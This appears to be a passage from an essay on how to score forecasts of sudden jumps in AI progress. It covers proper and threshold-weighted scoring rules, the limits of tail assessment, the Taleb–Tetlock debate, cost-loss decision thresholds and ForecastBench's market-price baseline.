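| Quarters counted | Alarmist, Brier | Calibrated, Brier | Alarmist, logarithmic | Calibrated, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2 with a jump | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| The 18 without | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
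| All 20 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 2.08 | 0.33 |

The alarmist easily wins if we count only the two quarters with jumps, but loses badly over all 20. Neither forecaster can tell which quarters will have a jump, so the alarmist's success in those two doesn't show an ability to predict jumps. Counting only the 18 quiet quarters would be just as misleading, because someone who always said 0% would get a perfect score.

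### The forecaster's dilemma

The alarmist's win on the jump quarters is an example of the forecaster's dilemma. To show that even an ideal forecaster can lose this way, Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that a well-informed forecaster can see in advance and a part that nobody can. The visible part accounted for a third of the variance. The perfect forecaster predicted the visible part, the uninformed one always predicted the long-run average of zero, and the extremist added 2.5 to the perfect forecast every time. The table gives the average size of their errors:

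| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Uninformed | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Over all outcomes, the extremist's average error is about four times the perfect forecaster's, but among the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist has the smallest error. Those outcomes average about 2.06, and on average only a third of that was predictable. The perfect forecasts are therefore about 1.4 too low, and the extremist's, which add 2.5 to them, are about 1.1 too high. The perfect forecaster made no mistake here, because most of what made these outcomes extreme was unpredictable.

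The reversal disappears when outcomes are easier to predict. By the same arithmetic, the perfect forecaster would win even among the highest 5% of outcomes if the visible part accounted for more than about 40% of the variance. Judging forecasters by extreme events is most misleading when those events are hardest to foresee, and the record so far suggests that AI jumps are.

Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in real forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to mid-2011. For the current quarter, a model with coefficients and volatility that changed over time had a better logarithmic score than a simpler model with fixed ones, 0.83 against 1.04 (lower is better). When they counted only the worst tenth or so of quarters, the simpler model scored better, 1.63 against 2.02. When they counted only inflation forecasts for quarters of high inflation, all four models, oddly, seemed better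 at predicting inflation four quarters ahead than in the current quarter.

### What a forecaster should say if only jumps count

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper, but they stop being proper if the judge selects or weights cases by their outcomes. Suppose that a quarter with a jump counts *w* times as much as a quiet one. A forecaster who believes that the chance of a jump is *p* then gets the best expected score by stating:

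*w* × *p* / (*w* × *p* + 1 − *p*)

If a forecaster believes a jump has a 10% chance and jumps get a weight of 9, the best answer is 50%. As the weight grows, the best answer approaches 100%, which is also the best answer when only the jumps count. For forecasts of a quantity, *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) shows that the best strategy is similar. The forecaster multiplies the believed probability of each value by its weight, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

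Selecting cases by information available before the forecasts are made doesn't cause this problem. Suppose a contest counts only quarters that follow the announcement of a much larger computing cluster, and a forecaster believes each of those quarters has a 25% chance of a jump. Everyone knows which quarters count before forecasting, so a quarter's inclusion gives no further information about whether a jump will happen in it. Reporting 25% still gives the forecaster the best expected score.

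Lerch and colleagues explain that selecting by the forecast itself, such as taking only the quarters to which someone gave a 30% chance, is also safe for checking calibration. Comparing two forecasters this way is riskier, because they may be able to influence which cases count. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that wants to know whether an expensive forecasting system, B, predicts heavy rain better than a cheap one, A. B's team sees A's forecast first, and the agency compares squared errors only on selected hours:

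| Hours counted | How a team can exploit the rule |
|---|---|
| At least 20 mm of rain fell | B's team always forecasts the amount it would expect if it knew that at least 20 mm would fall |
| A or B forecast at least 20 mm | B's team raises its forecast to 20 mm when it expects that figure to beat A's |
| Any of these happened | B's team does the same, and otherwise forecasts 19.9 mm when it expects less than 20 mm |
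| A forecast at least 20 mm | B's team can do nothing, but A's team can stop at 19.9 mm and avoid the comparison |

Suppose A forecasts 12 mm, and B's team thinks 10 mm and 26 mm are equally likely. The team's honest forecast is the average, 18 mm, but under the second rule that hour wouldn't count. If the team says 20 mm instead, the hour counts, and the team expects a squared error of 68 against 100 for A, so it gains by giving a slightly worse forecast.

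### Counting every case but weighting the thresholds

A contest can emphasise jumps without leaving out any quarters. It can start from the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores of the questions "will the outcome be above *z*?" for every value *z*. If *G*(*z*) is the forecast probability of "yes", and *o*(*z*) is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the formula is:

CRPS = ∫ (*G*(*z*) − *o*(*z*))² d*z*

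The score is in the same units as the forecast quantity, such as months, and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that the score is strictly proper.

The threshold-weighted version, which Gneiting and Ranjan developed, multiplies each question by a weight fixed in advance:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ *w*(*z*) × (*G*(*z*) − *o*(*z*))² d*z*

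To emphasise jumps, we can set *w*(*z*) to 1 above a chosen threshold and 0 below it. *Weighted scoring rules*, a page in the scoringrules software documentation, traces the idea to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler. It also describes another way to calculate the score, which is to transform the forecast and the outcome and then apply the ordinary CRPS. With this weight, the transformation raises every value below the threshold to the threshold.

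The weight *w*(*z*) applies to the questions, and every quarter still counts. The score remains proper because the weight doesn't depend on what happened. A forecaster who predicts a jump in a quarter without one is penalized.

Suppose three people forecast where an AI measure will be in a year, counted in months ahead of its earlier trend. Only three outcomes are possible, and any outcome more than 4 months ahead counts as a jump.

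| | On trend | 4 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| D | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| E | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Alarmist | 5% | 5% | 90% |

D is right about the chance of staying on trend but almost rules out a jump, while E is right about the jump but greatly underestimates the chance of staying on trend. D gave a 40% chance of exceeding each threshold from 0 to 4 months and a 1% chance of exceeding each one from 4 to 12. If the outcome is 12 months, D's CRPS is 4 × 0.60² + 8 × 0.99² = 9.28. The weighted version keeps only the second term, 7.84.

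| Score | D | E | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS if on trend | 0.64 | 2.04 | 10.09 |
| CRPS if 4 months ahead | 1.44 | 0.44 | 6.49 |
| CRPS if 12 months ahead | 9.28 | 6.84 | 0.09 |
| Expected CRPS | 1.74 | 2.04 | 8.01 |
| Weighted CRPS if no jump | 0.0008 | 0.08 | 6.48 |
| Weighted CRPS if a jump | 7.84 | 6.48 | 0.08 |
| Expected weighted CRPS | 0.78 | 0.72 | 5.84 |

D scores better than E on the ordinary CRPS because E's error about ordinary progress outweighs D's error about the jump. E scores better on the weighted version, which leaves out ordinary progress. Under both versions, the alarmist scores best whenever a jump happens but worst on average, so a judge who looks only at the jumps would still choose the alarmist, even with the weighted version.

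With only one possible size of jump, the weighted CRPS here is just eight times the Brier score for whether a jump happens. If jumps could be 12 or 24 months, the weighted CRPS would also distinguish between forecasters who agreed on the chance of a jump but expected different sizes.

The weighting also restored the correct order in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues. With all the weight on the highest 5% of values, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018, the uninformed one 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. The perfect forecaster's advantage over the uninformed one is tiny here, but it is much clearer in the ordinary CRPS over all values, where they scored 0.46 and 0.57.

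Meteorologists use the weighted score to compare AI weather models with older physics-based models. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses a version that first removes possible biases from each model's forecasts. This version measures how well a model could predict extremes after correction. The average includes cases in which nothing extreme happened.

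### Forecasts of a single number

Many AI forecasts give only one number. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to emphasise extremes fairly for these, and Taggart later found one. Taggart's method splits the squared error into a part for values below a threshold *a* and a part for values above it. If *x* is the forecast and *y* the outcome, the upper part is:

| Forecast and outcome | Penalty |
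|---|---|
| Both below *a* | 0 |
| Both above *a* | (*y* − *x*)² |
| Forecast below, outcome above | (*y* − *a*)² |
| Forecast above, outcome below | (*x* − *a*)² + 2(*x* − *a*)(*a* − *y*) |

The last row gives false alarms a large penalty. With a threshold of 4 months, forecasting 12 months when the measure stays on trend adds a penalty of 64 + 64 = 128.

Taggart tested the method on 10,000 simulated outcomes. One system made small errors below 10 and large ones above it, while the other's errors were the same size everywhere. Their total mean squared errors, 4.14 and 4.02, were too close to separate statistically, but the part of the error above 10 was 3.53 for the first system and 1.36 for the second. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) reports that a threshold-weighted squared error has also shown that meteorologists predict temperature extremes better than automated guidance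 does.

Squared error is less suited to rare jumps, though, because it rewards forecasters for reporting the average of what they expect, and a 10% chance of a large jump barely moves that average. D's average is 1.7 months and E's is 3.6, both below the 4-month threshold, so D and E get identical weighted scores whatever happens. Percentiles suit this case better, and Taggart's method also works for them. D's 95th percentile is 4 months and E's is 12, so asking forecasters for that percentile would reveal the disagreement about the jump.

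### Does weighting help us find the better forecaster?

Lerch and colleagues found that, with a limited number of cases, weighting usually didn't make the better forecaster easier to detect. An earlier study by Diks and colleagues had seemed to show that tests became more powerful as the weight moved further into the tail, but its simulations used more observations for more extreme thresholds to keep the expected number of tail events constant. When Lerch and colleagues tested the ordinary logarithmic score with the same number of observations, it did at least as well as the weighted scores, and much better at the most extreme thresholds.

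They then designed an experiment to favour weighting. The competing forecasts differed only above zero, neither was exactly right, and each test had 100 observations. Weighting helped when the true distribution had a thin upper tail, but made things worse when it had a heavy one, where extreme values are more common. As the threshold rose, the tests chose the better forecast less often, and the threshold-weighted CRPS chose the worse one more often.

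This happens because there may be no observations above a high threshold. The weighted score then depends only on how much probability each forecaster gave to the tail, and the forecaster who gave less gets the better score. Lerch and colleagues suspect that this also explains some of the apparent benefit in the thin-tailed case, where the forecast with the thinner tail happened to be better.

The same thing can happen to D and E. On the weighted CRPS, D gains 0.08 on E in each quiet period and loses 1.36 in each jump. After 20 independent forecasts, D is ahead if there has been at most one jump. The chance of that is 39%, even though D's 1% forecast is ten times too low. A lower threshold leaves fewer empty records but also gives more weight to ordinary progress.

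Holzmann and Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, replied that Lerch and colleagues had tested the wrong situation. They argued that weighting is meant to ignore a forecaster's performance outside the region of interest, so it helps most when someone is good inside that region and poor outside it, as E is. They simulated two forecasts, one wrong only in the lower half of the distribution and the other only in the upper half. Unweighted scores couldn't separate them because their overall errors were equally large. Scores weighted towards the upper half distinguished the forecast that was right there, though one of these scores failed to do so when very few observations passed the threshold.

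They also found a better way to weight. The censored likelihood score is a logarithmic score that treats everything outside the region of interest as a single outcome:

- If the outcome is in the region, the penalty is −ln(probability or density given to that value).
- If it isn't, the penalty is −ln(total probability given to everything outside the region).

For D and E, this is the ordinary logarithmic score for "will there be a jump?" On that score, D is ahead after 20 forecasts only if no jump has happened, which has a 12% chance. A related score, the conditional likelihood, depends only on how a forecaster spread probability within the region. It would be a poor choice for jumps because it leaves out how likely the forecaster thought a jump was.

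de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, proved that a test based on the censored likelihood is the most powerful one possible when we care only about a chosen region. Their result extends the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which supports the unweighted score when one forecast is true everywhere, to cases where one forecast is true inside the region and we have no view about the rest.

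In practice both forecasters are usually somewhat wrong, and de Punder and colleagues note that there is then generally no most powerful test. When they used real data on share prices, inflation and temperatures, the results still mostly favoured censoring over conditional scores. But those records were long. The share-price data alone covered 6,777 days, so even the worst 1% of days would provide dozens of cases.

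Holzmann and Klar's example shows how much data it can take to judge forecasts of the tail. They compared two models of daily changes in the S&P 500 share index over about 1,500 days. The model that allowed for more extreme changes was better overall, but the other model did better on all four scores weighted towards gains of at least 1%, significantly so on two. About 210 of the days had gains that large. A contest on AI jumps with one question a quarter and two jumps in five years has far less data, so even if weighting focuses the scores on jumps, there are too few to show which forecaster predicts them better.

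### Surprising benchmarks

It is fair to judge forecasters on a few surprising AI results if the same questions would have counted had the results been unsurprising. For example, it is fair to judge the 2022 tournament's participants on AI benchmarks separately from climate questions, because everyone knew each question's subject when they made their forecasts. But counting only the benchmarks on which models beat expectations would mean choosing questions by their results, which would favour anyone who forecast high scores everywhere.

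Questions that ask when something will happen can cause this problem even if nobody intends it. The Olympiad question had an answer by mid-2025 because an AI had already reached gold-medal level. If none had, the question would still have been open and missing from the early results. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of ten milestones a 10% chance of happening by a certain date, and one happens. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.81 if we count only that milestone, but 0.09 if we also count the other nine as "no" on that date.

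djbinder's list of the 100 most-mentioned open problems in mathematics, 32 of them resolved in six months, offers a fairer way to choose cases. Suppose that one forecaster had given each of the 100 a 32% chance and an alarmist had given each 90%. On the 32 solved problems, the alarmist wins by 0.01 to 0.46. On all 100, the alarmist loses by 0.55 to 0.22. The longer list is a fair test as long as papers about the new solutions didn't affect the ranking.

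| Cases counted | Fair for comparing forecasters? |
|---|---|
| Every AI question in a contest | yes |
| Benchmarks on which models beat expectations | no |
| Predictions of rapid progress that failed | no |
| Quarters after a type of announcement named in advance | yes |
| "When" questions answered so far | no, unless the open ones count as "not yet" |
| A benchmark someone chose because of its surprising result | no |

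In the third row, the sceptic makes the same kind of mistake as the alarmist. A list of failed AI predictions leaves out the ones that came true, so those who made the most predictions will look worst, however good their judgement was.

A surprising result is still useful evidence if we know how many quiet cases there were. A jump favours E over D by a factor of ten, because E gave it a 10% chance and D gave it 1%. Each quiet quarter favours D by a factor of only 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1, so it takes about 24 quiet quarters to cancel one jump. The alarmist gave the jump a 90% chance, nine times the calibrated forecaster's 10%, but each quiet quarter favours the calibrated forecaster by the same factor, so a single quiet quarter cancels the alarmist's success.

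## Can a probability score capture the stakes of an extreme jump?

The question "Will AI be more than six months ahead of its trend a year from now?" has the same answer whether AI ends up seven months or five years ahead. A forecaster can therefore earn the best possible expected score on it without knowing anything about how large a jump would be. The former options trader Nassim Taleb thinks this makes such scores nearly useless. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), he argues that people can forecast yes-or-no events well and still go bankrupt, because their losses depend on how large the events are.

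### Correct forecasts and ruinous losses

One of Taleb's examples is a fund that bets on calm markets. Each day it earns 1 − *x*², where *x* is the size of that day's price change in standard units. The fund correctly forecasts that the average daily change over a week will be less than 1:

| Daily changes | Average | Fund's result for the week |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71 | +2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0.71 | −18 |

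The forecast is equally right in both weeks, but the second week wipes out the fund. Morgan Stanley had a similar problem after it tried in 2007 to protect itself against a collapse in property prices, using bets that would pay off in a mild decline but lose money in a severe one. The bank lost $10 billion even though it was right that a crisis was coming.

The same problem arises with AI jumps. Suppose that two distributions both give a 5% chance that AI will be more than six months ahead of trend, but differ in their tails, meaning how quickly the chance falls for larger leads:

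chance of a lead above *x* months = 5% × (6 / *x*)^α

The number α is 4 for the lighter tail and 1.5 for the heavier one.

| | Lighter tail | Heavier tail |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a lead above 6 months | 5% | 5% |
| Above 12 months | 0.31% | 1.8% |
| Above 24 months | 0.02% | 0.63% |
| Above 60 months | 0.0005% | 0.16% |
| Average lead, if there is a jump | 8 months | 18 months |

A forecaster who says 5% has an expected Brier score of 0.0475 with either tail. But the average jump is more than twice as large with the heavier tail. If harm grows with the square of the lead and stops growing once the lead reaches ten years, the expected harm is about seven times as large.

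If jump sizes have a power-law tail with exponent α, the average jump above a threshold is α / (α − 1) times that threshold. Taleb notes that this ratio is above seven for α = 1.16, which corresponds to a fifth of the people owning four-fifths of the land. He uses this to defend people whom psychologists accuse of overestimating rare dangers. These people may be giving something closer to the expected harm when researchers ask them for a probability.

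An AI alarmist might say 20% when the true chance of a jump is 5% because the jump would be so severe. A proper score will still penalise the 20%, and it should, because nobody else can tell how much of the number reflects likelihood and how much reflects severity. It would be better to ask separately about the size of the jump.

Nobody knows how heavy the tail of the distribution of AI jump sizes is. The jumps that AI Impacts found in other technologies varied enough in size to suggest a heavy tail, but striking cases were more likely to be included in that sample.

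### Tetlock's reply

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran the research programme that identified the first superforecasters, once agreed with Taleb on much of this. Taleb and Tetlock (2013) wrote in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* that yes-or-no predictions capture most real-world risks poorly. They fell out during the COVID-19 pandemic. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) used the pandemic to show how single-number forecasts fail when outcomes have heavy tails, and called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert*.

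They say their programme never tried to estimate the chances of extreme outcomes. Its sponsors in US intelligence wanted better answers to questions that would soon have a clear result, so the organisers chose events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 such questions, the programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the control group, rival teams and a market of analysts with classified information.

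Tetlock and colleagues give forecasters the job of catching more real threats for a given number of false alarms, and leave policymakers to decide how many false alarms to accept. In their rough illustration, superforecasters who catch half of all events raise false alarms in 16% of the cases where no event occurs, and ordinary forecasters do so in 31%. If that skill carried over to an event with a 2% chance, the event would follow 6% of superforecasters' warnings and 3% of ordinary forecasters' warnings.

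But nobody has shown that the skill carries over. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. They add that neither side knows how rare an event has to be before the methods stop helping.

They also argue that precaution requires judging probabilities. Someone can tell a story of catastrophe about almost any technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, and governments can't prepare fully for every such catastrophe. Taleb's side accepts that some claims of risk are frivolous, but deciding which ones are frivolous means judging how likely each catastrophe is.

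I̶n̶ both arguments, the sound part is narrower than the rhetoric.

Taleb shows that a probability at one threshold isn't enough to decide what to do, but he goes too far in concluding that risk managers should never work with probabilities. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability, so a decision-maker needs probabilities for more than one threshold. Tetlock's division of labour works only if forecasters also tell policymakers how large a jump might be. Tetlock and colleagues accept this for extreme risks, and suggest asking for whole distributions and scoring them with proper rules that reflect what decision-makers care about.

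A simple way to do this is to ask the same question at several thresholds, such as 6, 12, 24 and 60 months. The threshold-weighted score from the previous section adds up the answers to such questions. Taleb objects that matching an open-ended loss would take infinitely many yes-or-no bets. With the heavier tail, leads of more than 60 months make up only 3% of jumps but contribute almost a third of the average lead, so a list that stops at 60 months misses a good deal. But if harm stops growing at some point, a short list can come close. Getting enough evidence is harder, because even with the heavier tail, only about one question in 160 would produce a lead of more than 24 months.

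### Why no score can settle how heavy a tail is

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that a forecast can get the tail completely wrong and still have an expected score as close as we like to the best possible one. This holds for every proper scoring rule, including those that put extra weight on extremes.

The proof uses a mixture of the two tails. Suppose jump sizes really follow the lighter tail, and a forecaster reports a mixture of 99% lighter tail and 1% heavier tail. Given a jump, the mixture makes a lead of more than 12 months only about 5% more likely than it really is, but it makes a lead of more than five years four times as likely, and one of more than fifty years a thousand times as likely. However small the heavier tail's share, it always accounts for most of the mixture's probability of a large enough jump.

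If λ is the share of the heavier tail in the mixture, Brehmer and Strokorb show that:

extra expected penalty ≤ λ / (1 − λ) × *C*

Here *C* is the extra penalty for forecasting the lighter tail when the heavier one is true. For the logarithmic score of a jump's size, *C* is 0.69 in this example, so the 1% mixture adds at most 0.007 to the expected penalty per jump. Shrinking λ brings this added penalty as close to zero as we like, but the extreme tail stays just as heavy. A similar calculation shows that a complacent forecaster, who reports only the lighter tail when the mixture is true, also incurs an expected extra penalty of at most 0.007 per jump.

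Scores can sometimes tell two tails apart, which is consistent with the theorem. If we knew that jump sizes followed either the pure lighter tail or the pure heavier one, about seven jumps would usually show which. With a 5% chance of a jump per question, that would take around 140 questions. But no score can rule out a small chance of something much worse mixed into the distribution.

How much this matters depends on whether harm has a ceiling. If harm grows with the square of the lead but stops growing once the lead reaches ten years, adding 1% of the heavier tail raises expected harm by only about 6%. Without a ceiling, the same 1% makes expected harm infinite. The theorem therefore matters most for catastrophes whose harm has no ceiling, the kind that worry Taleb.

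Scores can still assess less extreme features of a forecast. Brehmer and Strokorb mention high percentiles and the expected shortfall, which is the average outcome beyond a given percentile. A score can assess the expected shortfall only together with that percentile. In the example, the 95th percentile is six months for both tails, but the averages beyond it are 8 and 18 months. Asking for both numbers would show this difference, which the yes-or-no question does not.

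Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, avoid the limit by changing what they score. They keep only the largest observations and divide each by a threshold, which is the largest observation they left out. If the four largest leads were 30, 9, 7 and 6 months, the threshold would be 6 and they would score the ratios 5, 1.5 and 1.17. As the record grows, the threshold rises, and the ratios increasingly depend only on how heavy the tail is. They prove that the method identifies the right tail, given enough data from a heavy-tailed source. However, it does not score how often jumps happen, and a record with two or three jumps provides almost no usable data.

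### Checking the tail for calibration

Another approach is to check whether a forecaster's statements about extremes come true as often as they should. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, extended the theorem by showing that using several scores at once doesn't escape it. They then proposed two checks, which they apply at higher and higher thresholds:

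- Occurrence: divide the number of outcomes above the threshold by the number the forecasts implied. The ratio should approach 1.
- Severity: for each outcome above the threshold, find its place in the forecaster's own distribution of outcomes above it. A tenth should fall in the top tenth, a tenth in the next, and so on.

If 100 forecasts each gave a 5% chance of a jump and ten jumps happened, the occurrence ratio would be 2, because five jumps were expected. The severity check measures the size of the jumps. If a forecaster expected the lighter tail but the heavier one was true, 42% of jumps would fall in the top tenth of the predicted range.

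Allen and colleagues tested the checks on 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts from 112 weather stations in central Europe. They compared two statistical corrections to the same weather model, one using a logistic distribution, which has a light tail, and the other using a distribution designed for extremes. The logistic version scored about 1% better on the continuous ranked probability score and looked well calibrated overall, but it badly underestimated heavy rain, so anyone choosing by the score alone would have picked the version that gave worse warnings.

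The other version did much better on extremes. At 15 mm of rain, it passed the severity test but narrowly failed the occurrence test at the usual 5% level. At 5 mm, it passed the occurrence test but failed the severity test. The tests assumed that the forecasts were independent, which is doubtful for neighbouring stations on the same day.

Weather researchers have started to use the idea. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) applies both checks to AI weather models, and *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) suggests adding a penalty for poor tail calibration during training. But the rainfall data contained roughly 400 cases above 15 mm, far more than the AI jumps anyone will soon observe. Tail calibration, like ordinary calibration, also doesn't show that a forecaster can tell when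 a jump is coming.

### When is a precaution worth taking?

Decision-makers don't always need to know the whole tail. In the cost-loss model, which meteorologists have long used, a precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. If it costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50, it is worth taking when the probability of the event is above 1/50, or 2%.

Suppose that the true chance of a jump is 3%, and compare a forecaster who says 0.5% with one who says 3%:

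| | Forecast of 0.5% | Forecast of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score | 0.0297 | 0.0291 |
| Decision | do nothing | take the precaution |
| Expected cost | 1.5 | 1 |

The lower forecast raises the Brier score by only 2% but raises the expected cost by 50%.

In this model, a larger jump causes a larger loss. Suppose that each month of lead causes a loss of 2, which the precaution would prevent. An average jump then causes a loss of 16 with the lighter tail and 36 with the heavier one, so the precaution is worth taking when the chance of a jump is above 6.3% with the lighter tail or 2.8% with the heavier one. At a 5% chance, the right decision is to do nothing with the lighter tail and to act with the heavier one. Taleb's objection therefore matters in practice, because two people can agree on the probability and get identical scores but need to do opposite things.

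We can turn any such threshold into a proper score. The weighted scores described earlier add up the penalties for false alarms and misses over many thresholds. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) describes the version for a single threshold θ, which penalises a forecaster only when the forecast leads the user to the wrong decision.

At θ = 2%, the penalty is 0.02 for a false alarm and 0.98 for a miss. Multiplying by 50 gives 1 and 49, exactly what the user loses in each case compared with someone who knew the outcome in advance. In the example, the expected penalty is 0.0294 for the forecast of 0.5% and 0.0194 for the forecast of 3%.

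The threshold score is proper and measures what the user cares about, but it ignores differences between forecasts that lead to the same decision. Someone who believes the chance is 3% can therefore report 3% or 90% and expect the same penalty. By the same rough calculation as for forecasters A and B earlier, it would take about 1,800 independent questions to separate these two forecasts on the threshold score, compared with about 1,150 on the Brier score.

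### One plot for every threshold

Users have different thresholds, and contest organizers may not know them. Ehm and colleagues suggest calculating the average penalty at every threshold from 0% to 100% and plotting the results. They call the plot a Murphy diagram, after the meteorologist Allan Murphy. The area under the curve is half the Brier score.

The table gives five points on the expected curves of the three forecasters from the earlier 100-question contest, in which jumps occurred on 5% of questions on average. A always says 1%, B always says 5%, and C says 30% on ten questions and 2.2% on the other 90.

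| Threshold | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2% | 0.049 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 4% | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| 10% | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| 50% | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

C is never worse than B, and B is never worse than A. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster does at least as well on every proper score, so there is no need to choose a particular score. If the curves cross, which forecaster is better depends on how bad each kind of error is for the user.

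In the table, a user with a 2% threshold gains nothing from C's ability to tell when a jump is more likely, because both B's and C's forecasts are always above 2% and the user takes the precaution every time. With a 4% or 10% threshold, C is much more useful than B. This supports Taleb's view when the stakes are most extreme, since a permanent precaution can then make sense whoever is forecasting. The kind of foresight Tetlock studies is more useful when precautions are more expensive.

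In practice, curves often cross. Ehm and colleagues plotted ten artificial forecasters that gave probabilities for the same 21 events. Only three of the 45 pairs had one forecaster that was at least as good as the other at every threshold. The researchers also compared economists' forecasts of US recessions over 186 quarters with those of a simple model based on interest rates. The economists did better at every threshold, but the difference was statistically clear only at low ones.

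The plot doesn't solve the shortage of jumps either. If a contest ends without one, whoever gave the lowest probabilities will still come first, or tie for first, at every threshold.

### Who decides what a missed jump costs?

Tetlock and colleagues argue that forecasters should supply the probabilities and policymakers should decide when to sound the alarm, because that decision involves values. This separation also helps with scoring. If forecasters could set the penalties themselves, an alarmist would penalise misses heavily, a sceptic would penalise false alarms heavily, and each could win by their own standard.

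It is less obvious which users should set them. Suppose that an AI company would pay the whole cost of a precaution, 1, but would suffer only a tenth of the loss of 50 from an unexpected jump. Members of the public might suffer the whole loss but pay only a tenth of the cost:

| Who decides | Cost of the precaution to them | Loss to them | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 1 | 5 | 20% |
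| Someone who counts all costs and losses | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| The public | 0.1 | 50 | 0.2% |

All three could accept the same 1% forecast and still disagree about what to do. A public authority that counts everyone's costs has the best claim to set the threshold. But it would probably have to rely on the company to estimate the cost of a delay, and the company has a reason to exaggerate it.

The argument for penalizing missed jumps heavily is that some losses are permanent. Taleb points out that average performance means little for someone who will eventually be ruined, and that mistaking a bear for a stone is worse than the reverse. But Tetlock and colleagues warn that extreme penalties for misses would give a veto to anyone with a frightening enough story. If a missed jump does 10,000 times as much harm as the precaution, the threshold for acting is 0.01%. No realistic track record could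 show whether a forecaster can tell 0.005% from 0.02%, so the decision would depend almost entirely on the harms assumed.

Ehm and colleagues quote the economist Andrew Patton, who thinks forecast users should name the exact penalty they will apply in advance. Ehm and colleagues agree that organisers should do this whenever they reward forecasters, who need to know what they are aiming for. But they add that forecasts often serve many groups at once, and that users may not know how much each kind of error would harm them, or may want to keep that secret. In those cases the full curve is more useful, because readers can look up their own threshold.

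Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. If preparing was justified above a 2% probability, the briefings should have changed the decision. With a threshold of 0.2%, the president should already have been preparing, and with a threshold of 20%, even the 10% forecast would not have been enough.

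## How should a forecasting contest on AI jumps be run?

A contest on AI jumps would need to score forecasters against a strong simple forecast, as ForecastBench already does for other topics. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half concern data series such as stock prices, and half come from prediction platforms, where a crowd has already set a price that works as a probability. Entrants on the main leaderboard can see that price, so they can do fairly well by copying it.

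### The score for copying the price

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 423,396 forecasts on market questions with known answers. Of the 527 entries with enough answers to test, 442 were significantly worse than the market price. None was significantly better after correction for the number of tests.

We can work out the score for copying from the institute's own formula. For each question, the institute subtracts the price's Brier score from the entrant's, using the price on the day forecasts were due. Someone who submitted exactly that price would get zero. The institute then adds back the price's average Brier score over all market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, and converts the result to the Brier Index:

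(1 − √0.0769) × 100 = 72.3

But the price entrants see is about ten days older. Where Dominus had both prices, the older one scored 0.0076 worse, which lowers the result to 70.9.

| Forecaster, market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system, the top AI entry | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters, median | 75.6 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Copying the price shown to entrants | 70.9 |
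| The institute's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same kind of models, without the price | 51.5 |
| Always saying 50% | 50.0 |

In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger confirm that the market's Brier score sets each question's difficulty and that the price shown is usually ten days old. They also found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

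Dominus overstates one point by saying that 442 entries lost to the price they were shown. The test used a newer price, which is harder to beat, so some of the 442 may have matched the older price that entrants saw. Still, most entries on the published leaderboard failed to beat either price, with 239 of 273 scoring no better than the newer one and 204 no better than the older one.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters did beat the newer price on tests without the correction. Dominus considers those tests fair because other people had singled out both before the analysis. That argument works better for the superforecasters, who were a comparison group from the start, than for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because it ranked first on largely the same data.

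### A human baseline from 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had forecast only once, in July 2024, working largely alone and with little updating. The AI systems had improved since then and were answering different questions. The institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

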